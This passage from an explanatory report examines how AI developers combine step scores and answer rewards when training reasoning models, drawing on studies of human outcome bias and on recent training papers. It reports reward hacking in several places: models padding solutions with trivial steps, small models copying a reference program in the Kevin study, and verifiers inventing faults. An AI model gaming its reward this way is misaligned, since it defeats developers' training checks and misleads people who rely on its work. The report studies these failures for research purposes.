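The easiest remedy is to ask evaluators to disregard a result they have seen, but the evidence that this works on people is poor. Fischhoff's students couldn't do it, and Baron and Hershey's students showed outcome bias even when they thought outcomes shouldn't count. Directing attention to the decision itself may help more. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which outcome bias shrank when people first considered what the decision makers had intended. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's point of view at the time.

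Judging the steps before the result is known prevents the bias. Approving an action before anyone carries it out, as in MONA, has this advantage. But evaluators who don't see the result also lose a useful warning of mistakes. The physicists who wrote the problems for Chandra and colleagues found errors in their own solutions only because a model's answers disagreed with theirs. Labellers could get both benefits by marking the steps first, then seeing the answer, and changing a mark only if they can point to the mistake.

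This arrangement can still introduce a bias if labellers reread only the solutions with wrong answers. Suppose they find 60% of faulty steps on a first reading and half of the rest on a second. They will then find 80% of the faulty steps in solutions with wrong answers but only 60% in solutions with right answers. Solutions that reach the right answer by luck will look sounder than they are. Rereading a random sample of solutions with right answers would show how large the bias is.

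Developers can measure the answer's influence on a judge model directly by giving it the same solution three times, once with the correct answer, once with a false answer presented as correct, and once with neither. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, the judge won't remember its earlier ratings. Some changes in its marks would be reasonable, because an unexpected answer is a reason to doubt a step that is hard to check. But if the judge changes its mark for "18 × 2 = 36", which it can check completely, the answer has biased it.

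Developers can also have one judge mark the steps and a separate program check the answer. The answer key then can't influence the marks, but the judge may still make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even an imperfect checker helps if its shortcuts differ from the model's. By that standard, a copy of the model would be a poor choice of judge.

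Hiding the answer key from a judge also achieves little if the judge can solve the problem. Any capable model will work out that edging the 3-by-6 bed costs 41 dollars, and could then be too lenient about the false step that led to that answer. Hiding works better for results that nobody can work out in advance, such as whether a patient survived an operation.

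## Ways to combine step scores with results

A developer who can score the steps and check the answer still has to combine the two scores into one reward. Organizations have long faced the same problem when judging people's work. Some average a score for method with a score for results, others set limits on method and reward results within those limits, and many have different people judge the two. Each arrangement has a counterpart in AI training.

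### Weights, limits and separate judges

A weighted score adds marks for method to marks for results. Chang and colleagues used one for the hybrid group in their forecasting tournament. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in the other, so a teacher with terrible lessons and excellent exam results can earn the same middling mark as one with excellent lessons and terrible results.

Banks often prefer limits like those in the first section, which reward returns only within set risks, because they don't want a large profit to excuse a reckless bet. Patil and colleagues give the example of guidelines based on risk-adjusted return on capital, which is profit divided by the capital the bank sets aside in case the investment fails. A trader who makes $12 million with $100 million set aside scores 12%, while one who makes $10 million with $50 million set aside scores 20%. Doubling a bet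 doubles both profit and set-aside capital, so a trader can't raise the score just by betting more.

Banks also commonly put a risk department in charge of the limits and don't tie its staff's pay to the traders' profits. The staff then have no financial reason to forgive a forbidden trade that made money, though they may still show outcome bias if they know how the trade turned out.

Patil and colleagues warn that hybrids often go wrong. Their evidence is indirect, since much of it comes from studies of teams whose members were rewarded for both their own work and the team's. Members tended to concentrate on one goal at the expense of the other, and performance suffered. Competing goals can also leave people unable to decide. A reward formula can't paralyze a model in this way, because it always produces a number. But a model can still concentrate on one goal if one part of the score is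 easier to raise than the other, which is common in training.

### Strong pay for the measurable task

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, is the standard analysis of this problem. In one of its examples, a teacher may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking because her pay depends on test scores, which don't measure them.

A simplified version shows why. A worker puts effort $a$ into a task the employer can measure and effort $b$ into one the employer can't. The cost of this effort to the worker is

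$$\tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12 b^2 + k\,ab$$

The last term means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. The employer pays $p$ for each unit of measured work, and the worker gets satisfaction worth $q$ from each unit of unmeasured work. The worker does best by choosing

$$a = \frac{p-kq}{1-k^2}, \qquad b = \frac{q-kp}{1-k^2}$$

With $k$ and $q$ both at 0.5, raising the pay from 0.5 to 0.8 increases measured work from 0.33 to 0.73 and cuts unmeasured work from 0.33 to 0.13. At a pay of 1, unmeasured work stops. This happens even though total effort rises and the worker is no lazier or less honest than before. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should sometimes pay less for the measurable task than it seems to deserve, or put the two kinds of work into separate jobs.

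A model's answers and reasoning can compete for resources such as a limited number of words, even though a model doesn't get tired. Rewarding only answers also does nothing to preserve good reasoning if training erodes it. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found such a decline in chess. They first taught two models to analyse positions in a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the model predicted how play would continue and estimated the chance of winning, and then it picked the best move. Next they trained the models on chess puzzles, rewarding good moves but not the analysis.

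Both models improved from finding the best move 21% of the time to about 54%. But they less often chose the move that their own analysis gave the highest chance of winning. One model did so in 72% of replies, down from 96%, and the other in 31%, down from 98%. The first model also examined fewer different moves, an average of 1.65 instead of 2.20. As with the teacher, the part of the work that the reward measured improved while the rest got worse. The experiment can't show whether competition for space caused the decline or the analysis drifted.

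### A formula for each design

Let $P$ be a solution's step score from 0 to 1, and let $O$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weighted score from the first section is then

$$R = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\,O$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the steps. The counterpart of a bank's risk limit is a gate, which pays for the answer only if the steps reach a minimum standard $\tau$:

$$R = \begin{cases} O & \text{if } P \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

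Developers can also give credit for progress. If $V_t$ is the model's chance of reaching the correct answer after step $t$, that step earns

$$r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Suppose the model solves the 4-by-6 flower-bed problem 80% of the time. After the false step "4 × 6 = 24 metres", its chance of success falls to 75%, so that step earns −0.05. The next step corrects the length to 20 metres and raises the chance to 95%, which earns 0.20. Giving the correct total raises it to 100% and earns the last 0.05. The credits add up to 0.20, which is the answer's reward of 1 minus the starting 0.80. This always holds because the values in between cancel. Progress credit can therefore move reward between steps without making a wrong solution earn more in total than a right one.

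Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this result, that a model that maximizes progress credit also maximizes the original reward. They also prove that this guarantee fails if the reward for each step is the chance of success itself. A model with a 90% chance of success could then collect another 0.9 for every empty step it added, while under progress credit it would get nothing for those steps.

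The last design uses step scores only to select among finished answers and leaves them out of the reward. A developer can do this when the model is in use, by showing the user the solution with the highest-scoring steps, or during training, by choosing which attempts the model learns from.

### Three solutions under each reward

Three solutions to one problem show where these designs differ. Solution A is correct, but its steps are clumsy and score 0.4. Solution B is wrong, but its polished steps score 0.95. Solution C reaches the correct answer through a flaw that the grader misses, so its steps also score 0.95.

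| Design | A: correct, clumsy | B: wrong, polished | C: correct, hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.975 |
| Gate at 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total progress credit, starting from a 50% chance | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selecting the correct answer with the best steps | Rejected | Rejected | Kept |

With equal weights, the clumsy correct solution still beats the polished wrong one. The order reverses when

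$$0.95\lambda > 0.4\lambda + (1-\lambda), \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > \tfrac{1}{1.55} \approx 0.65$$

The gate never rewards a wrong answer, but a strict gate also gives no reward for a correct answer reached through clumsy reasoning. If most of a model's early solutions are clumsy, it may have almost nothing to learn from.

None of these designs deals with C, because the grader missed its flaw and no way of combining the scores can recover information that neither score contains. The weighted score ranks C above A whatever the weight on the steps, and selection even favors C.

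Equal weights have another drawback when training compares attempts. Under the first section's method, which subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, A gets a weight of −0.08, B −1.18 and C +1.26. The update therefore makes A, the honest correct solution, slightly less likely. With an answer-only reward, A's weight would have been +0.71.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which audits how models reach their answers to hard science questions, offers a case for gates. It conjectures that answer-only rewards teach models to guess an answer and check whether it fits, because this always earns more reward than giving up and as much as a derivation. It suggests penalizing the method as well as the result, but did not test this in training. Guessing and checking is also a legitimate way to solve many problems, so a gate would need to reject it only where the task calls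 for a derivation.

### When every attempt fails

On a hard question, all the attempts in a comparison group may be wrong. An answer-only reward is then 0 for all of them, so the group doesn't change the model. A weighted score still differs between attempts if their step scores differ. Three wrong solutions with step scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55 get weights of about +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84, so the step scores alone determine how the group changes the model.

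Lowering $\lambda$ hardly helps here. If the steps count for 1% of the reward instead of 50%, the differences between the three rewards shrink by a factor of 50, but so does the standard deviation, so dividing one by the other gives the same weights as before. Even if a developer adds a small step score as a harmless extra, it alone determines the weights on questions the model can't yet solve and on easy questions that every attempt gets right.

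Scoring the steps of attempts that reach a wrong answer can help the model learn from failures that an answer check would waste, provided the scores are accurate. Otherwise, the scores reward reasoning that is merely polished, in attempts where there is no correct answer to support it. Giving credit for steps only when the answer is correct, or using step scores only to choose among correct answers, avoids that risk but gives up the information from failed attempts.

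Checking only results can also go wrong when honest attempts fail. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics chips. Smaller models often cheated by copying the reference program they were supposed to improve on. When no honest program worked, the copies were probably the only attempts to earn a reward, and comparing attempts within a group magnified that reward. If only one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9, but if eight succeed, each gets 1. Switching to a stronger model reduced the cheating but didn't end it, so the researchers added a gate that gave no reward to any program that called certain ready-made functions from the standard library.

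### Adding, averaging or taking the weakest step

The worked example treats the step score as a single number, but a developer first has to compute that number from the scores of many steps. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.95, and the model then pads it with five trivial steps, such as restating the question, that score 0.99 each.

| Step score | Original solution | Padded solution |
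|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 7.35 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Weakest step | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Padding a solution with extra steps raises its score if the step scores are added and, to a lesser extent, if they are averaged. It slightly lowers the score if they are multiplied, which is how Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for each step equal to the logarithm of its probability of being correct. Adding these rewards ranks solutions in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. According to the textbook, such a reward can still teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

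*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work that identified summing step scores as a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Replacing the sum of future step scores with the lowest of them substantially reduced reward hacking. However, using the lowest score means that one wrongly rejected step can give a good solution a low score. A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would find fault with 64% of sound 20-step solutions.

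### Can results replace step scores?

A developer might avoid these difficulties by using only results. Jia and colleagues, who proved the result about progress credit, also showed that under certain conditions, learning from results alone is not much harder than learning from step scores. Many researchers had assumed it was, because a single score for a long solution gives little information about any one step.

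Their argument starts from the fact that attempts overlap. If step X followed by step Y earns a total of 2, and X followed by Z earns 1, then Y is worth one point more than Z. With enough overlapping attempts, a regression can estimate what each step is worth from the totals alone. The error in predicting a new model's total reward is then at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

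Here $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of scored attempts. $C$ is large if the new model often takes steps that were rare in the data. The logarithm depends on $|\mathcal R|$, the number of candidate reward functions in the regression, and on $\delta$, the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.

The formula has no term that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in that sense learning from results is no harder than learning from step scores. Learning from results can still require far more data. If nothing else changes, a solution ten times as long needs a thousand times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

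Two conditions limit what this means for language models. First, the total must equal the sum of the step scores, but an answer check scores only the final answer. In the 3-by-6 flower-bed problem, the answer earns full marks although the first step is wrong, and no regression on such answers would reveal the mistake. Second, the same steps must recur in many attempts, but each new word a model writes follows a long passage that may never occur again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage essentially disappears if one treats every word as a step and everything before it as the situation.

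The result also assumes a fixed collection of attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to gather its own. The paper gives an efficient method for learning from results under suitable conditions, but it also constructs a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only totals needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward. If the learner sees a score for each step, the number grows roughly with the square of that complexity.

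### DeepSeek's turn away from step scores, and partly back

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published some of the most detailed accounts of the rewards used to train a major reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded equally for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. This training raised its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

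DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- Training against a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining that model costs computing time and complicates the whole process.

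DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It described this as one of its own setbacks and did not claim that the approach can't work. Its three reasons all concern the grader, not how people or models respond to being judged.

The finished model, R1, did receive some scores for its written reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. For general requests, one reward model scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. Another scored safety from the entire response, including the reasoning. Long training on these preference-based rewards led to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 updates.

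Later in 2025, DeepSeek went back to scoring reasoning for a task in which checking final answers doesn't help. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to write proofs and another, the verifier, to grade each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned reward for matching mathematicians' grades on sample proofs. But it could still earn that reward by giving a faulty proof the right grade while criticizing faults that didn't exist. The researchers trained a third model to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score, so a right grade for invented reasons earned nothing. The third model's average score for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before.

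The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

$$R = F\,(0.76\,s + 0.24\,z)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the reply has the required format and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, and $z$ is the quality of the self-assessment. This formula combines a gate, a weighted sum and judges with different duties. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns 0, while a worthless proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Candour therefore pays, but never as much as a correct proof does.

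DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, using a large amount of computing at test time. The best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so a lenient verifier can't explain the result. But the researchers changed many things at once, so the score doesn't show how much this reward contributed. The verifier graded whole proofs, so DeepSeek had not returned to scoring each step separately.

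Other leading developers disclose less about how they combine rewards. OpenAI aims not to grade written reasoning, and Google does not penalize its content, but neither policy specifies how the company combines the other parts of the reward. DeepSeek's accounts date from 2025 and may not describe its current training.

### Trials of mixed rewards

Smaller experiments compare the designs more directly. Palandye and colleagues used a program to match each step against a reference solution, and trained the same small model with five different weights on the step scores.

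| Weight on the steps | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 53.8% |

The model did best when only the steps counted, but the step score still included some credit for the result, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer. The researchers attribute the dip at 10% to conflicting signals, but they report only one figure for each weight, so ordinary variation between training runs might also explain it.

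More correct answers didn't mean better reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was logically well formed in 22% of solutions after training on steps alone, 40% after training on answers alone and 60% after training with a 90% weight on steps. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which credits step-only training with more valid reasoning. The step-trained model wrote long solutions with repeated steps and contradictions, even though the reward penalized excessive length. Giving the answer a small weight seems to have limited these problems.

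Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a learned process reward model instead of reference solutions in *Beyond Correctness*. They compared an answer-only reward, a reward that combined the answer with the average step score, and a method that used step scores only to select training attempts. In the third method, the model generates more attempts than it will learn from. A filter keeps the correct attempts with the highest-scoring steps and a random sample of the wrong ones, in balanced numbers where possible. The reward for the attempts that remain depends only on the answer.

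| Model | Answer only | Step scores in the reward | Step scores for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

The figures are average accuracies over five sets of mathematics problems. Including step scores in the reward hurt all three models. The Qwen models' replies kept getting longer because verbose, repetitive steps raised the average score. Selection avoided this and gave modest gains, though it takes extra computing to generate attempts that the filter discards.

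The filter was better at preventing this kind of gaming than at finding bad reasoning. A Claude model judged that 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers before training contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the half with the worst step scores removed 66% of the answers with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% expected from discarding half at random. After training, the share with flawed reasoning on test questions was 8% with answer-only rewards and 6% with selection. So answer-only training doesn't always damage reasoning, although it did in chess.

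In chess, Kim and colleagues had a reliable way to check the steps. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, supplied reference values for the model's claims about continuations and winning chances. Simple rules checked others, such as whether a move captured a piece. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda\,(w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_K r_K)$$

where each $r_k$ scores one kind of claim. The weights $w_k$ shifted during training towards the claims the model was worst at, rather as a coach spends more time on a player's weakest stroke.

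With step scores, the models found the best move about as often as with the answer-only reward. But the move they chose was the best one according to their own analysis in 98% of cases, compared with 72% and 31% without step scores. Their estimates of winning chances were also more accurate than before reinforcement learning. A small model trained on grade-school mathematics showed the same pattern. About 76% of its answers were right with either reward, but step scores raised the share of correct calculations from 66% to 91%.

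These gains don't prove that the written analysis produced the moves, because a model could choose a move first and then write the highest winning chance next to it. Three AI judges also preferred the step-trained models' explanations to those of answer-trained models with similar accuracy. But only the step-trained models had learned the tidy format, which probably helped their scores for clarity and completeness.

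Rule-based scores can also make a model worse. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 small scoring programs and added them to a fixed reward for the answer and its format. The fixed reward alone gave an F1 (a measure of correctness from 0 to 1) of 0.609. The best single addition gave 0.787 and the best combination 0.795, so nearly all of the gain came from one good program. With five programs picked at random, F1 fell to 0.047, and the model almost lost its ability to answer. The researchers ranked the programs on the same test questions that they used for the final comparison, which probably overstates the gains somewhat but can't explain such a large drop.

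### Predicting winners and predicting failures

The human evidence does not predict which design will work best. In the forecasting tournament, scoring results alone worked best, an equal split between results and process came second, and scoring process alone came last. Palandye and colleagues' model produced the opposite order. Ye and colleagues found that mixing in step scores made answers worse, while Kim and colleagues found that it improved the reasoning without affecting answer quality. The source of the step scores seems to matter more than their weight. Scores based on comparison with a reference solution or a chess engine helped, while scores from a learned grader encouraged padding. How well a manager understands good method matters in the same way, but the experiments on people rarely varied it.

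The human research was better at predicting what would go wrong. The chess models neglected their analysis, much as workers in Holmström and Milgrom's account neglect a task that isn't rewarded. Models that padded their steps resembled the team members who concentrated on one goal at the expense of the other. In a model, these failures can arise simply because the score leaves something out or because one part of it is easier to raise than another.

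A developer can look for both failures by recording step scores and answer scores separately, since the total can rise while one of them falls. Solutions like C do well on each score, so to find them an expert has to reread a sample of the solutions with high scores on both.
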